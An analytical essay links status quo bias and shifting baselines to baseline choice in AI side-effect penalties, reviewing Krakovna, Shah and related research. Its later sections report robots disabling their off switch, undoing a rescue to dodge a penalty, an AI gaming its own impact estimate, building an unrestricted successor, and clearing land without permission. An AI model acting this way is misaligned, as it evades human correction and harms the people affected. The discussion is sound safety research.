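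Economists still disagree about what these experiments show. Plott and Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap between buying and selling prices could disappear when participants had practice and a clear explanation of how the prices would be set. Bostrom and Ord caution that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, and that keeping a mug for that reason is not irrational. They therefore restrict status quo bias to mistakes about which option is better.

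Loss aversion can also make people's choices depend on wording alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options were the same, but only 22% of this group took the certain one. The baseline is everyone dying in the first wording and nobody dying in the second.

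The same thing could happen with the resident of the sealed housing, who was 5 points worse off on the earlier-state baseline and 5 points better off on the no-action baseline. Someone who counts losses double would score the move at −10 on the first and +5 on the second. The choice of baseline would then change the size of the score as well as its sign, and an AI company would have an obvious interest in which baseline its customers used.

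Omission bias is a preference for harm that results from doing nothing over lesser harm that results from acting. People usually preserve the status quo by doing nothing, so omission bias is easy to confuse with status quo bias. Ritov and Baron separated the two in 1992 with cases in which something would change unless the person acted. People still tended to prefer inaction, which suggests that omission bias explains some of what looks like status quo bias.

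With a fast-growing AI industry, the two biases would lead people to support opposite policies. A person attached to today's air would want to stop the industry, while a person who disliked intervening would let it grow. Survey questions about whether people "prefer the status quo" could easily mix up these two groups.

People may also favour things just for existing, or for being old. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) cites a review by the psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall, who conclude that people tend to regard existing things as good and longer-lasting ones as better. In one of their experiments, people thought better of acupuncture when told that it had existed for 2,000 years than when told it had existed for 250. Age can be weak evidence of quality, since bad medicine might die out, but bloodletting also lasted more than 2,000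 years.

### Shifting baselines

People who are loyal to what exists protect only what exists at the time. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses against them. The next generation then treats the smaller stocks as normal. Stocks can collapse over a century without any generation seeing more than a moderate decline.

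Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers of different ages around the Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that the large species had ever been common there.

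Pauly's worry applies to sealed housing. The people who moved in would remember the outdoors, but their grandchildren would probably regard filtered air and artificial light as normal and might think of the outdoors as a remote place. If engineers later offered to clean up the land and open the doors, status quo bias could lead the grandchildren to refuse. By then, public opinion would be a poor measure of the damage, and a record of the earlier conditions would be much more useful.

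However, a shifted baseline is sometimes appropriate. People now expect most children to live to adulthood, and it would be perverse to ask them to treat each survival as surprising because of 18th-century death rates. The fishery scientists Pauly described went wrong because they were trying to measure a decline and had forgotten where it started. Someone deciding what people are owed today may have good reason to use today's standards, especially when these are higher than the old ones.

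### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed their test for any quantity that can go up or down, which they call a parameter. Suppose someone thinks that changing a parameter in one direction would have bad consequences overall. We then ask whether they think a change in the opposite direction would also be bad overall. If they do, they need to explain why no change to the parameter could improve our position. If they can't, we have reason to suspect them of status quo bias.

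Their main example is human intelligence. Many people think that a safe method of raising everyone's intelligence would do more harm than good, perhaps by making people more competitive or better at inventing weapons. Hardly any of them would want to lower everyone's intelligence to get the opposite effects. They therefore seem committed to thinking that the current level of intelligence is about right, which would be quite a coincidence.

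The coincidence is easiest to see on a graph. Let G(x) be how good the consequences are when the parameter has the value x. At most values the curve slopes up or down, so a small step in one direction is an improvement. Small steps in both directions make things worse only at a local optimum, the top of a hill on the graph. A typical curve has few of these, so without some further reason we shouldn't expect the present value to be at one.

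Bostrom and Ord consider four such reasons. The first is evolutionary adaptation. If a larger or smaller heart had served our ancestors better, natural selection would probably have given us one, so the present ratio of heart size to body size may well be about right. But this argument works only if the parameter plays the same role now as it did in the Pleistocene, its trade-offs are the same, evolution had enough time to find the best value, and what helped our ancestors reproduce also makes our lives go well. The argument fails for our sweet tooth because sugar is no longer scarce. Bostrom and Ord think it also fails for intelligence, partly because larger brains needed food that was hard to get then and is easy to get now.

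People can also defend the status quo by appealing to transition costs, without claiming that it is the best possible arrangement. The metric system may be better than American units, but replacing every road sign and retraining every mechanic might be too expensive to be worthwhile. Bostrom and Ord answer that such costs are paid once, while the benefits of an improvement can last forever. Their answer is persuasive when the cost is replacing school textbooks, but it would be less so if the transition killed people or if a mistake were too expensive to reverse.

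Risk is a third reason. A change that is more likely to help than to harm can still be a bad bet if the possible harm is much larger than the possible gain. For example, a hypothetical change with a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 200 has an expected value of 9 − 20, or −11. Bostrom and Ord insist that the possible gains must be counted too. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could easily have listed dangers but could hardly have foreseen music or novels. They add that greater intelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as pandemics, so keeping things as they are is also risky.

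The last reason comes from person-affecting ethics, which holds that we should benefit people who exist or will exist whatever we decide, but have no general reason to create people with better lives. If the change would cause different people to be born, as in Parfit's non-identity problem, its benefits to them may not count in its favour. Bostrom and Ord reply that existing people could still gain, for instance by having more capable doctors in their old age. They also note that nearly everyone would think it a bad idea to select embryos for severe cognitive disabilities, so anyone who uses this defence has to explain why similar reasons don't support selecting for higher intelligence.

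The test doesn't always favour change. If a safe treatment would make everyone four inches taller, we could reasonably refuse it, because doorways and cars suit our present height and being taller has no obvious benefit. Some critics of a change pass the test more simply, because they would welcome a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to parents choosing their children's genes, but he seems to think that parents already control their children too much, so he isn't defending the status quo.

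Clarke (2016) argues that the test needs modifying, that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to pass it, and that it is useful in fewer cases than they thought. Bostrom and Ord mention another limit, which matters a great deal for AI. The test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. Someone can oppose both warming the Earth by 30 °C and cooling it by 30 °C without believing that its current temperature is ideal. They might think 1 °C cooler would be best.

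### The double reversal test

Transition costs and risks are hard to estimate, and people could exaggerate them to protect a preference that they already had. Bostrom and Ord therefore designed a second test to take account of all four reasons at once. It has four steps:

1. Start with a parameter that people think it would be bad overall either to raise or to lower.
2. Imagine that some natural factor is about to move it in one direction, and ask whether we should intervene to keep it where it is.
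3. If so, imagine a later time when the natural factor is about to disappear, and ask whether we should then reverse our intervention.
4. If not, there is a strong initial case for making the intervention even if the natural factor had never appeared.

In Bostrom and Ord's example, a chemical that will cause mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by enough to offset the damage, and it seems clear that people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to vanish. People will slowly recover from the damage but keep the benefit of the therapy, so they will become more intelligent than people were before the accident. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to pour more poison into the water to prevent this. They argue that if it is good to end up with the therapy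 and no poison, it would also have been good to take the therapy if there had never been any poison.

The test sets two ideas of the status quo against each other. When people take the therapy, they preserve the present level of intelligence. When they later decline to add poison, they preserve the course events will take if they do nothing. A person who sides with the status quo both times ends up with the enhancement they originally opposed.

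The test may not fully account for risk. By the time the chemical disappears, people have lived with the therapy for many years and would have noticed if it caused cancer. Someone considering the therapy in a town with clean water has no such record, and could reasonably refuse it now while agreeing that the people in the example should keep it. Bostrom and Ord discuss a related reply, that people would have got used to the therapy, but they think this would make too little difference. The test also covers only consequences. Bostrom and Ord accept that there may be a moral difference between making a change and allowing one, and the test isn't meant to settle that question.

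### Oxygen and lifespan

The oxygen level in air, which Bostrom and Ord did not discuss, is a good parameter for trying their reversal test. Air is about 21% oxygen, and most people would object to an AI system that moved the level far in either direction. At sea level, people become confused and may pass out when oxygen falls to around 10%. At levels well above 21%, fires start easily and spread fast, and pure oxygen at normal pressure damages the lungs within a day or two.

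Evolutionary adaptation easily justifies the objection to both changes. Oxygen has the same role in the body as it had in the Pleistocene, and its level has changed by less than 1% over the past 800,000 years, so natural selection has had plenty of time to adapt our lungs and blood to it. Breathing easily is as good for our well-being as it was for our ancestors' reproduction. The double reversal test gives the same result. If a natural process were removing oxygen, we should build machines to replace it. If the process then stopped and the machines were about to push oxygen to 35%, we should switch them off, so there is no case for building them now.

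This argument doesn't show that 21% is exactly right. People in La Paz, more than 3,600 metres up, take in about a third less oxygen with each breath, and many Tibetans have inherited traits that help them live with less. A change from 21% to 20.9% would harm hardly anyone. Because we evolved to tolerate a range of levels, the test supports a limit on how far oxygen may move but doesn't determine exactly where that limit should be.

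The present human lifespan is much harder to defend. Bostrom and Ord discuss *Beyond Therapy*, a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, which worried that much longer lives might be worth less because people would lose sight of their mortality. The council noticed that this might also be a reason to shorten our lives. It said it would not favour doing so and did not regard the present average as ideal either. Bostrom and Ord think the council owed its readers an argument for why a longer life would be worse, which it never gave.

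Evolution is unlikely to supply one. Natural selection favours people who have children and raise them successfully, and it has little reason to keep anyone healthy at 110. Longer lives would have some transition costs, such as redesigning pensions, but these seem small beside decades of extra life. (Bostrom has since used the deaths caused by ageing in an argument about when to build superintelligence.)

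A critic might do better by pointing to permanent costs. If people lived for 300 years, a dictator might rule for 250 of them, and old scientists might stay in their jobs and keep defending mistaken theories. But these arguments also seem to support shorter lives, since dictators and scientists would be replaced sooner if everyone died at 60. To pass the test, the critic has to explain why the losses from death outweigh the benefits of faster replacement below our present lifespan but not above it. That is possible, because a 60-year-old may still have children to raise or work to finish, but it would be surprising if the balance changed at the age when people happen to die now.

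The critic's position is stronger against very large changes. Someone could welcome an average lifespan of 100 and oppose one of 1,000 without favouring the status quo, because the best lifespan might lie somewhere in between. Person-affecting ethics wouldn't help the critic much, at least for treatments given to people already alive. If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, but a person-affecting view gives little weight to people who are never born. Reasonable people will probably keep disagreeing about lifespan, and an AI system that used today's average as its baseline for harm would favour one side of that disagreement.

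### Existing things and better replacements

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011), the critic of Nozick's proviso, defends a bias toward keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He describes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value it contains. A person can value it as the particular thing it is, as an art lover might refuse to exchange one painting for a slightly better one. A person can also value it because of a special relation to it, such as having owned it since childhood. Cohen adds more briefly that we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes.

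As Nebel states the principle, we have a reason to preserve valuable things that exist now, even if we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. This reason can be outweighed. Nebel illustrates the principle with the biblical story of Job, whose children are killed and who later has ten more. Even if the second family were just as delightful as the first, it would be bizarre for Job to conclude that he had broken even.

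Nebel uses this principle to defend some preferences that Bostrom and Ord would suspect of bias. He calls any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo a "status quo bias", rational or not, and argues that it is sometimes rational. Suppose that raising and lowering human intelligence would each destroy something valuable about our present ways of life. A person could then oppose both changes for that reason, and pass the reversal test without claiming that our current level of intelligence is a local optimum. Nebel says that this defense is only partial, because the reasons for greater intelligence might still be stronger.

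Cohen tried to avoid the reversal test by saying that it concerns the value of consequences, while his principle concerns how we should treat valuable things. Nebel doesn't think the two are so separate. He imagines that you could save two drowning strangers by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. Considering only the number of deaths, it would be better to take it. But Nebel finds it plausible that the world in which you let your mother keep the lifebuoy is better overall, partly because you act rightly in it. If acting rightly can make an outcome better, then so can preserving what we ought to preserve. Consequentialists will reject this, since they think an act is right because its outcome is better, but most of them would not accept Cohen's principle anyway.

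Cohen's principle applies only to things that are valuable in themselves. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, changing every sign and giving every driver matching memories. Parliament would have no reason to prefer the left just because people drive there now. Similarly, nobody cherishes particular molecules of oxygen, so the principle gives us no reason to object if a machine replaces them. People who want to protect the air therefore need the argument from adaptation, although they may need Cohen's principle to protect an old forest.

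Other philosophers have tried to explain the same intuitions differently. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason to preserve things on our psychological attachment to them. Breaking an attachment is painful, so we have a reason to favour a thing somebody is attached to over one nobody is. Quigley notes that people can become attached even to things of fairly neutral value. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable. On that view, a modern copy of a medieval cathedral might be more beautiful than the original but less valuable. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) goes further and defends the bias itself, arguing that such inborn inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. This claim needs more support,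 since some inborn inclinations, such as a taste for sweet food, may no longer be adaptive.

Preferring whatever exists can seem contradictory. Someone might prefer a forest to a garden while the forest exists, and prefer the garden once it has replaced the forest. Nebel answers that these preferences need not conflict, because they are held at different times and from different starting points. But he accepts that this raises a problem about people who learn to like what they can't escape. Amartya Sen's examples include a "dominated housewife" whose wishes have shrunk to fit her situation. Nebel argues that domination gives her reasons not to want it, so her preference for it is irrational and does not show that she is better off that way. The same could be true of children who grow up in sealed housing and say that they have no wish to go outside. If the outdoors would be much better for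 them, their contentment shows only that they have adapted well.

Nebel also suggests a more technical reason to use the status quo as a baseline. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that one outcome can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. In his example, two years of terrible torture seem better than four years of slightly milder torture, and four years better than eight years of something milder still. After enough of these steps, the last life in the series contains only an extra mosquito bite each month, and that life is clearly better than the one with two years of torture. If Temkin is right, we may be unable to rank several options against each other, but we could still compare each with the status quo and choose the one that improves on it most. In the sealed-housing example, changing the baseline did not change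 the order of the options because each had a fixed score, but Temkin denies that outcomes always have such scores. Nebel offers the idea tentatively, and many philosophers would rather reject one of the steps in Temkin's series.

He is also cautious about his main conclusion, because people who accept Cohen's principle may give it too much weight or use it to excuse a preference they held for other reasons. The principle does not support keeping injustice or harm, even when these come with something valuable. The pyramids are worth preserving, for example, but their value would have been a poor argument for keeping slavery in ancient Egypt.

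### Replacing a forest with something better

Suppose an AI system offers to replace an old forest with an artificial landscape. The replacement would have cleaner air, more species, fewer floods and no ticks, and nearly everyone who toured a model of it would say it was more beautiful. The people who live nearby still refuse. Bostrom and Ord's arguments can be applied to this case, and so can Cohen's, though none of them discussed quite this case.

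The reversal test is of little use here, because replacing a forest isn't a change along a single scale. If the parameter is the area of wild forest, the residents can say they would welcome more, and they pass the test in the same way as Sandel. If the parameter is the quality of the environment, they would presumably be happy for the air to improve and the floods to stop. They object to losing the forest, and the test can't be applied to that loss because it has no opposite.

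The double reversal test is more useful. Suppose a drought kills some of the trees, and the AI system adds artificial ones to provide shade and clean the air. When the drought ends and the forest grows back, it would be silly to pull down working artificial trees just to restore the old level of shade. So the residents should probably have accepted them before the drought, if there was room for them. But this only supports adding artificial trees to the forest. The example would support clearing the forest only if people thought it right to stop the old trees from growing back.

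Cohen's principle explains the residents' refusal much better, but we need to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose the forest is worth 60, the artificial landscape is worth 65, and existing things get a bonus of 10. The forest then scores 70, and the residents should keep it. If the new landscape were worth 80, they should accept it, though they would still have reason to regret losing the forest. If the bonus had no limit, people would have to keep every valuable thing forever, including a village hospital on a site where a much better one could go.

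The bonus also favors whoever acts first. If the AI system replaces the forest with the artificial landscape overnight, without permission, the landscape becomes the existing thing and scores 75. A replanted forest would be worth at most 60, and possibly much less, because young trees would lack the age and history of the old ones. Cohen's principle therefore gives the residents a reason to stop the system beforehand but no reason to replant afterward. They need the entitlement baseline to demand restoration or compensation on the grounds that the system had no right to clear the forest.

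Quigley's account has a similar weakness over a longer period. The residents' attachment is a strong reason to leave the forest alone while they are alive. If the system waited until they had died, and meanwhile persuaded their children to spend their holidays elsewhere, much less attachment would remain to respect. Cohen would still count the forest as a particular valuable thing, whether or not anyone visited it.

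Even Cohen's bonus may not protect much of the natural world from a system that keeps improving its offers. Suppose that the residents accept a landscape worth 72 over the forest's 70. With the bonus, the new landscape then scores 82, so they keep it until the system offers one worth 83. If this continues, every replacement is a large enough improvement to satisfy a moderate conservative, but within a few decades nothing old is left in the valley. Someone who wants to avoid this has to protect certain places outright, as Baum and Owe would protect the Earth, instead of weighing each one against the next offer.

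## Baselines in AI systems designed to avoid side effects

A person can tell an AI system to leave a forest alone, but no one could list everything it should leave alone. In reinforcement learning, designers give a system a numerical reward for doing its task, and the system learns to act in whatever way earns the most reward. It gives no weight to anything the reward leaves out. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase in its way, and designers who add a penalty for breaking the vase may forget to add one for hurting a cat. In the late 2010s, several researchers looked for a way to cover all such cases with one general instruction to do the task and otherwise leave the world as it is. To turn this into a formula, they had to choose a baseline that defines "as it is".

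### Penalties and their baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the method a general form. At each step, the system receives:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the actual state and the baseline state)

The "distance" measures how different the two states are, and β is a weight that the designers choose. A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible changes. A ban would stop a robot from making an omelette, however much people wanted one, because that requires breaking eggs. If irreversible changes are penalized instead, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the reward for saving a second by walking through the vase is too small to outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

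The designers also choose the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

- The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the system began to act. This is the earlier-state baseline of the previous sections.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the system had done nothing since it began. This is a no-action baseline.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the system had done everything it did up to the last step, and then nothing. Krakovna and colleagues adapted it from work by Alexander Turner and others.

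They use "nothing" to mean an action with the same effect as switching the system off for one step. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had instead imagined that nobody ever switched the system on. The difference between these baselines is Norcross's distinction between an inactive agent and an absent one.

### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, simulated worlds in which a robot moves one square at a time. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a customer, who eats it when it arrives. The robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can reach it equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt.

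With the starting-state baseline, the robot compares every later state with one in which the sushi was uneaten. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the robot cannot bring it back, so it is penalized for a change the customer made. It can reduce the penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. A much more powerful system with the same baseline would have a reason to stop people from felling trees, demolishing old houses or doing anything else that the system could not reverse.

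The inaction baseline removes this problem, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the robot had done nothing. But it creates another when the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The robot earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, but the intact vase then differs from the baseline, in which the vase breaks. The robot receives a penalty for this difference at every step until the episode ends.

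Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is 2 points a step and 15 steps remain. If the robot leaves the vase somewhere safe, it ends with 50 − 30, or 20 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt after one step, it keeps about 48 points, and the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior offsetting. A medical system rewarded once for curing a patient who would otherwise have died could have the same reason to undo the cure.

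Under the stepwise baseline, the robot receives a penalty for the rescue only once, in the same step as the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so putting it back would add a penalty and no reward.

In its simplest form, however, this baseline misses delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, it would fall even if the robot did nothing at that step. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two predicted futures at each step. In one, the robot takes the action and then does nothing. In the other, it does nothing from the start. The vase breaks only in the first, so the robot is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

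### Relative reachability

The simplest way to measure distance is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But if a robot breaks one vase, it can never get back, and it can't get any further from the baseline by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues wanted the penalty to grow with the damage, so they proposed relative reachability:

d(actual; baseline) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

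S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state s in S. R(x; s) is how easily the system could get from x to s. In the undiscounted version, in a predictable world, R is 1 if the system could ever get there and 0 if it couldn't. In the discounted version, R shrinks with each step, for instance by 1%, so a state ten steps away has an R of about 0.90. The formula gives the average loss of reachability across all states, and the "max" keeps gains for some states from cancelling losses for others.

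If everything else about the room is ignored, a room with two vases has four possible states, because each vase is either intact or broken. If the robot does nothing, all four states remain reachable. If it breaks one vase, only two remain reachable, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, only one remains reachable, and the penalty is 0.75.

The penalty grows with the damage, but it levels off sooner than most people would want. If a room has a hundred vases and the robot breaks k of them, the same calculation gives a penalty of 1 − (½)^k. Breaking the first vase adds 0.5, and breaking the other ninety-nine adds slightly less than 0.5 in total. A robot that had already broken ten would have almost no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning the weights from human feedback. This would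 help, but the system would then need to know a good deal about human values, and the penalty was partly meant to make that unnecessary.

The researchers ran a simple learning algorithm on each gridworld for 10,000 episodes with each of 20 random seeds, and compared relative reachability with other measures. The table shows what their robots did under the discounted version of relative reachability. It also includes a test in which a robot could disable its own off switch.

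| Test | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the customer's food | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Vase on the belt | Saves it | Saves it, then puts it back | Saves it |
| Box in the way | Pushes it where it can be moved back | Same | Same |
| Off switch | Leaves it working | Disables it | No result |

A badly chosen baseline could be worse than no penalty. On a scale from 0 (unwanted behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour), robots with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world, and the starting-state baseline reduced this to 0. In the vase world, they scored 0.98 with no penalty and 0 with the inaction baseline. The penalty clearly helped in the box world, where robots without it pushed the box into a corner and scored 0.

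The off switch result probably follows from penalising only losses. A robot that does nothing gets switched off, so one that stays on can only gain options compared with that baseline. When Krakovna and colleagues also penalised gains, the robots left the switch alone. However, such a penalty also makes it harder for a system to make changes that people want.

These experiments were designed to isolate particular faults and did so clearly, but they are weaker evidence that the successful combinations would work elsewhere. For every combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a measure of good behaviour that the robot couldn't see. Designers of a real system would have no such score. The exact calculation also requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, which is infeasible in any world much larger than a small grid.

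### The open door and the winding road

The stepwise baseline did best in the tests, but Krakovna pointed out in 2020 that it fails when a system should clean up after itself. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go out for groceries. From then on, doing nothing would leave the door open. The robot may already have been penalized for the risk that a stranger walks in, but the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door. The ordinary inaction baseline, in which the door stayed shut, would give the robot a reason to close it.

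The same thing can happen with far worse results. Suppose a self-driving car accelerates along a straight road toward a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. When it accelerates, it is penalized for the predicted collision, because it would hit the pedestrian if it did nothing further. Once it is moving, the collision is the default outcome. Braking does not cancel the earlier penalty, and the car may even be penalized for changing the course of events.

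The incentive that made the robot put the vase back on the belt would also make it close the door, so a baseline that removes the incentive prevents the useful action along with the unwanted one. Krakovna suggested keeping the ordinary inaction baseline and changing the task reward instead. If the robot earned 5 points for every step on which the vase was safe, rather than 50 points once, it would lose 5 points a step by returning the vase to save 2. This seems right where designers can say which results they want to last, a much shorter list than everything they want left alone.

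But cleaning up can do harm if it comes too late. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, that people may have made decisions that depend on a change the system made long ago. If an AI drained a marsh and people then built a town there, the inaction baseline could give the AI a reason to flood the town.

Doing nothing can be a poor baseline for a system that drives a car. On a winding road, a car that does nothing runs off the road at the next bend. Krakovna and colleagues note that a system using the stepwise baseline would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one without knowing the task.

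An AI that runs an air supply has to keep acting to prevent a disaster, as a driver does on a winding road. If it did nothing, the plant would stop and the residents would suffocate, so the stepwise baseline would not penalize it for letting the air slowly get worse. Armstrong and Levinstein's version does better if the AI took over from human engineers, who would otherwise still be running the plant. It doesn't help the crew stranded on Mars, who would have died without the AI. Both versions set the crew's baseline at death, so the AI's reason to keep them alive would have to come from the task reward, not from a penalty for changing the world.

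### What became of impact penalties

By 2023, Naiff and Goel could find no baseline without serious faults, and they thought choosing one was only a third of the problem. Designers must also specify which changes matter. Counting rearranged atoms is a poor measure because almost anything an AI does rearranges a vast number of them, and counting large objects is not much better. Naiff and Goel describe Armstrong's example of an AI that finds its work has very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everybody would be trivial in comparison. Like Dalrymple's boundaries, a penalty for side effects requires somebody to list which changes count.

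A system has to use its own model of the world to predict both the baseline and the effects of its actions, so it could lower its penalty by learning to predict that its actions change very little. Naiff and Goel found hardly any research on this problem. They also report Armstrong's argument that a system forbidden to gain power could build a second system that was free to gain it.

The penalty's weight, β, must be high enough to restrain the system but low enough to let it do something useful. Designers could start with a high weight and lower it until the system begins to do its task, but this works only if the system becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. They might not notice when it had become dangerous, since a powerful system could foresee long-term effects that they could not.

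Naiff and Goel suggested that systems could learn from human feedback what counts as a large impact, perhaps with a separate classifier trained on people's ratings. They thought people would agree about impact more readily than about values. For example, they argued that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a very large change. They regarded ChatGPT's refusals as an early instance of the approach, in which refusing was the option of doing nothing. They noted that users had found many ways around the refusals.

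This proposal is more practical than computing reachability, and it could use what a large model already knows about the world. But raters can have shifting baselines, as the young fishers did, and the designers would have no formula to check for the mistake.

### What an intact vase is evidence of

In a different line of research, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that leaving things alone seems like a good idea because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a robot enters a room where someone has been living and finds a fragile vase intact in the middle of the floor, the occupant has probably been walking around it, which is evidence that they want it intact.

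The strength of this evidence depends on how long Alice has lived there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless person has a 20% chance of breaking the vase each month and a careful person has a 1% chance. After a year, the chance that the vase is still whole is 0.8¹², or 7%, for the careless person and 0.99¹², or 89%, for the careful one. Finding it whole is therefore about 13 times as likely if Alice is careful.

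Shah and colleagues' algorithm applies this reasoning to everything in the room at once. It represents Alice's preferences as a set of numbers, θ, with one number for each feature of the room, such as broken vases or apples in a basket. For any θ, it calculates how Alice would probably have behaved if she usually, but not always, did what best satisfied those preferences. It then adds up the probabilities of all past sequences of events that end in the present state and chooses the θ with the largest total. The robot acts on a weighted sum of these inferred preferences and the task reward.

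In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, someone has to keep a toy train running. The train stops for good if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. There were two batteries when Alice began. Now there is one and the train is still running, so the algorithm infers that she wants the train to run and doesn't mind using up batteries. The robot delivers the last battery to the train, even when its task reward is only for reaching a door. Shah and colleagues also tested a penalty for any deviation from the present state and a penalty based on relative reachability. Both penalties counted delivering the battery as a side effect, and with either one, the robot let the train stop when the task reward was only for reaching the door.

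In another gridworld, a toy train runs by itself. A robot penalised for any deviation from the starting state broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. A robot using Shah and colleagues' method left it running. Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to interfere with other people's activities, since it takes the starting state as its reference. The result is some evidence against this, though a single gridworld can't settle the matter.

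The method failed when the vase was somewhere Alice would never have walked. An intact vase there was no evidence of her wishes, and the robot broke it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she might have broken the vase, and it avoided breaking it. The algorithm also assumed that the robot knew exactly how its world worked and could consider every possible past, which is feasible only in very small worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) partly removed this limitation by training models to simulate people's actions backward in time. In the MuJoCo physics simulator, their algorithm could reproduce a specific skill from a single snapshot of an expert performing it. This was technical progress, but a snapshot of one trained movement is much easier to interpret than the state of a city.

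### Reading preferences from air and shelter

Shah and colleagues mention one preference that their method would miss. We want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but we didn't put it there, so an algorithm that looks for signs of human effort would find none. They thought this limitation mattered little for household robots but might matter for more capable systems.

A sealed building contains many such signs, including running fans, spare filters on a shelf and a record of repairs. People paid for all of these when they could have bought something else, so the method should infer, as with the batteries, that the residents badly want clean air. It would therefore protect manufactured air and ignore natural air, while the bare-nature baseline does the reverse. The ozone layer is an intermediate case, since an algorithm with information about the Montreal Protocol could treat governments' restraint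 as evidence of what people want, like Alice's path around the vase.

A system could fill the gap with evidence about people's choices in other places. Divers, submarine crews and astronauts go to great trouble to have oxygen, and it is easy to infer that everyone else would do the same if they had to. But the state of the air in a particular town would not provide evidence of those choices.

The present state also reflects what people could afford. If a town has filthy air and no filters, its people may be poor rather than indifferent. An algorithm could allow for this if it modeled their budget accurately, but if it assumed they could have bought filters, it would infer that they didn't want them. The state of a town also doesn't show whose wishes shaped it. A factory owner may have accepted the smoke for the sake of profit, while everyone else wanted it gone.

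The method becomes much less reliable once an AI has changed the world, because Shah and colleagues' reasoning supports treating the present as a guide to what people want only while people are shaping it. A new system switched on in the tenth year of the sealed-housing example would find the outdoors ruined and the buildings perfectly maintained. If it assumed that people had done all this, it might conclude that they preferred to live indoors and had never cared much about the outdoors.

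### Harm as a number

Penalties for changing the world treat a broken vase and an injured person as the same kind of change. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson try to measure harm to people directly by turning the counterfactual comparative account of harm into a formula. For each outcome the default action might have had, they subtract the person's actual utility from the utility the person would have had, counting negative results as zero. The harm is the average of these results, weighted by the probability of each outcome given what actually happened.

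In their medical example, a disease kills 50% of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, so a system that evaluates only outcomes would rate the treatments equally. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, while half of those killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated. If the default is no treatment and survival is worth 1, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, for treatment 2. Treatment 2 also saves more people who would otherwise have died (40% of all patients, compared with 30%), but the extra benefit and the extra harm cancel out.

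A system can account for harm by maximising utility minus λ times harm, where λ is its aversion to harm. With λ at 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

The result depends on the default action. The next table repeats the calculation with each treatment as the default, assuming that how a patient would do on one treatment is independent of how they would do on the other.

| Default action | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
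|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.16 | 0 |

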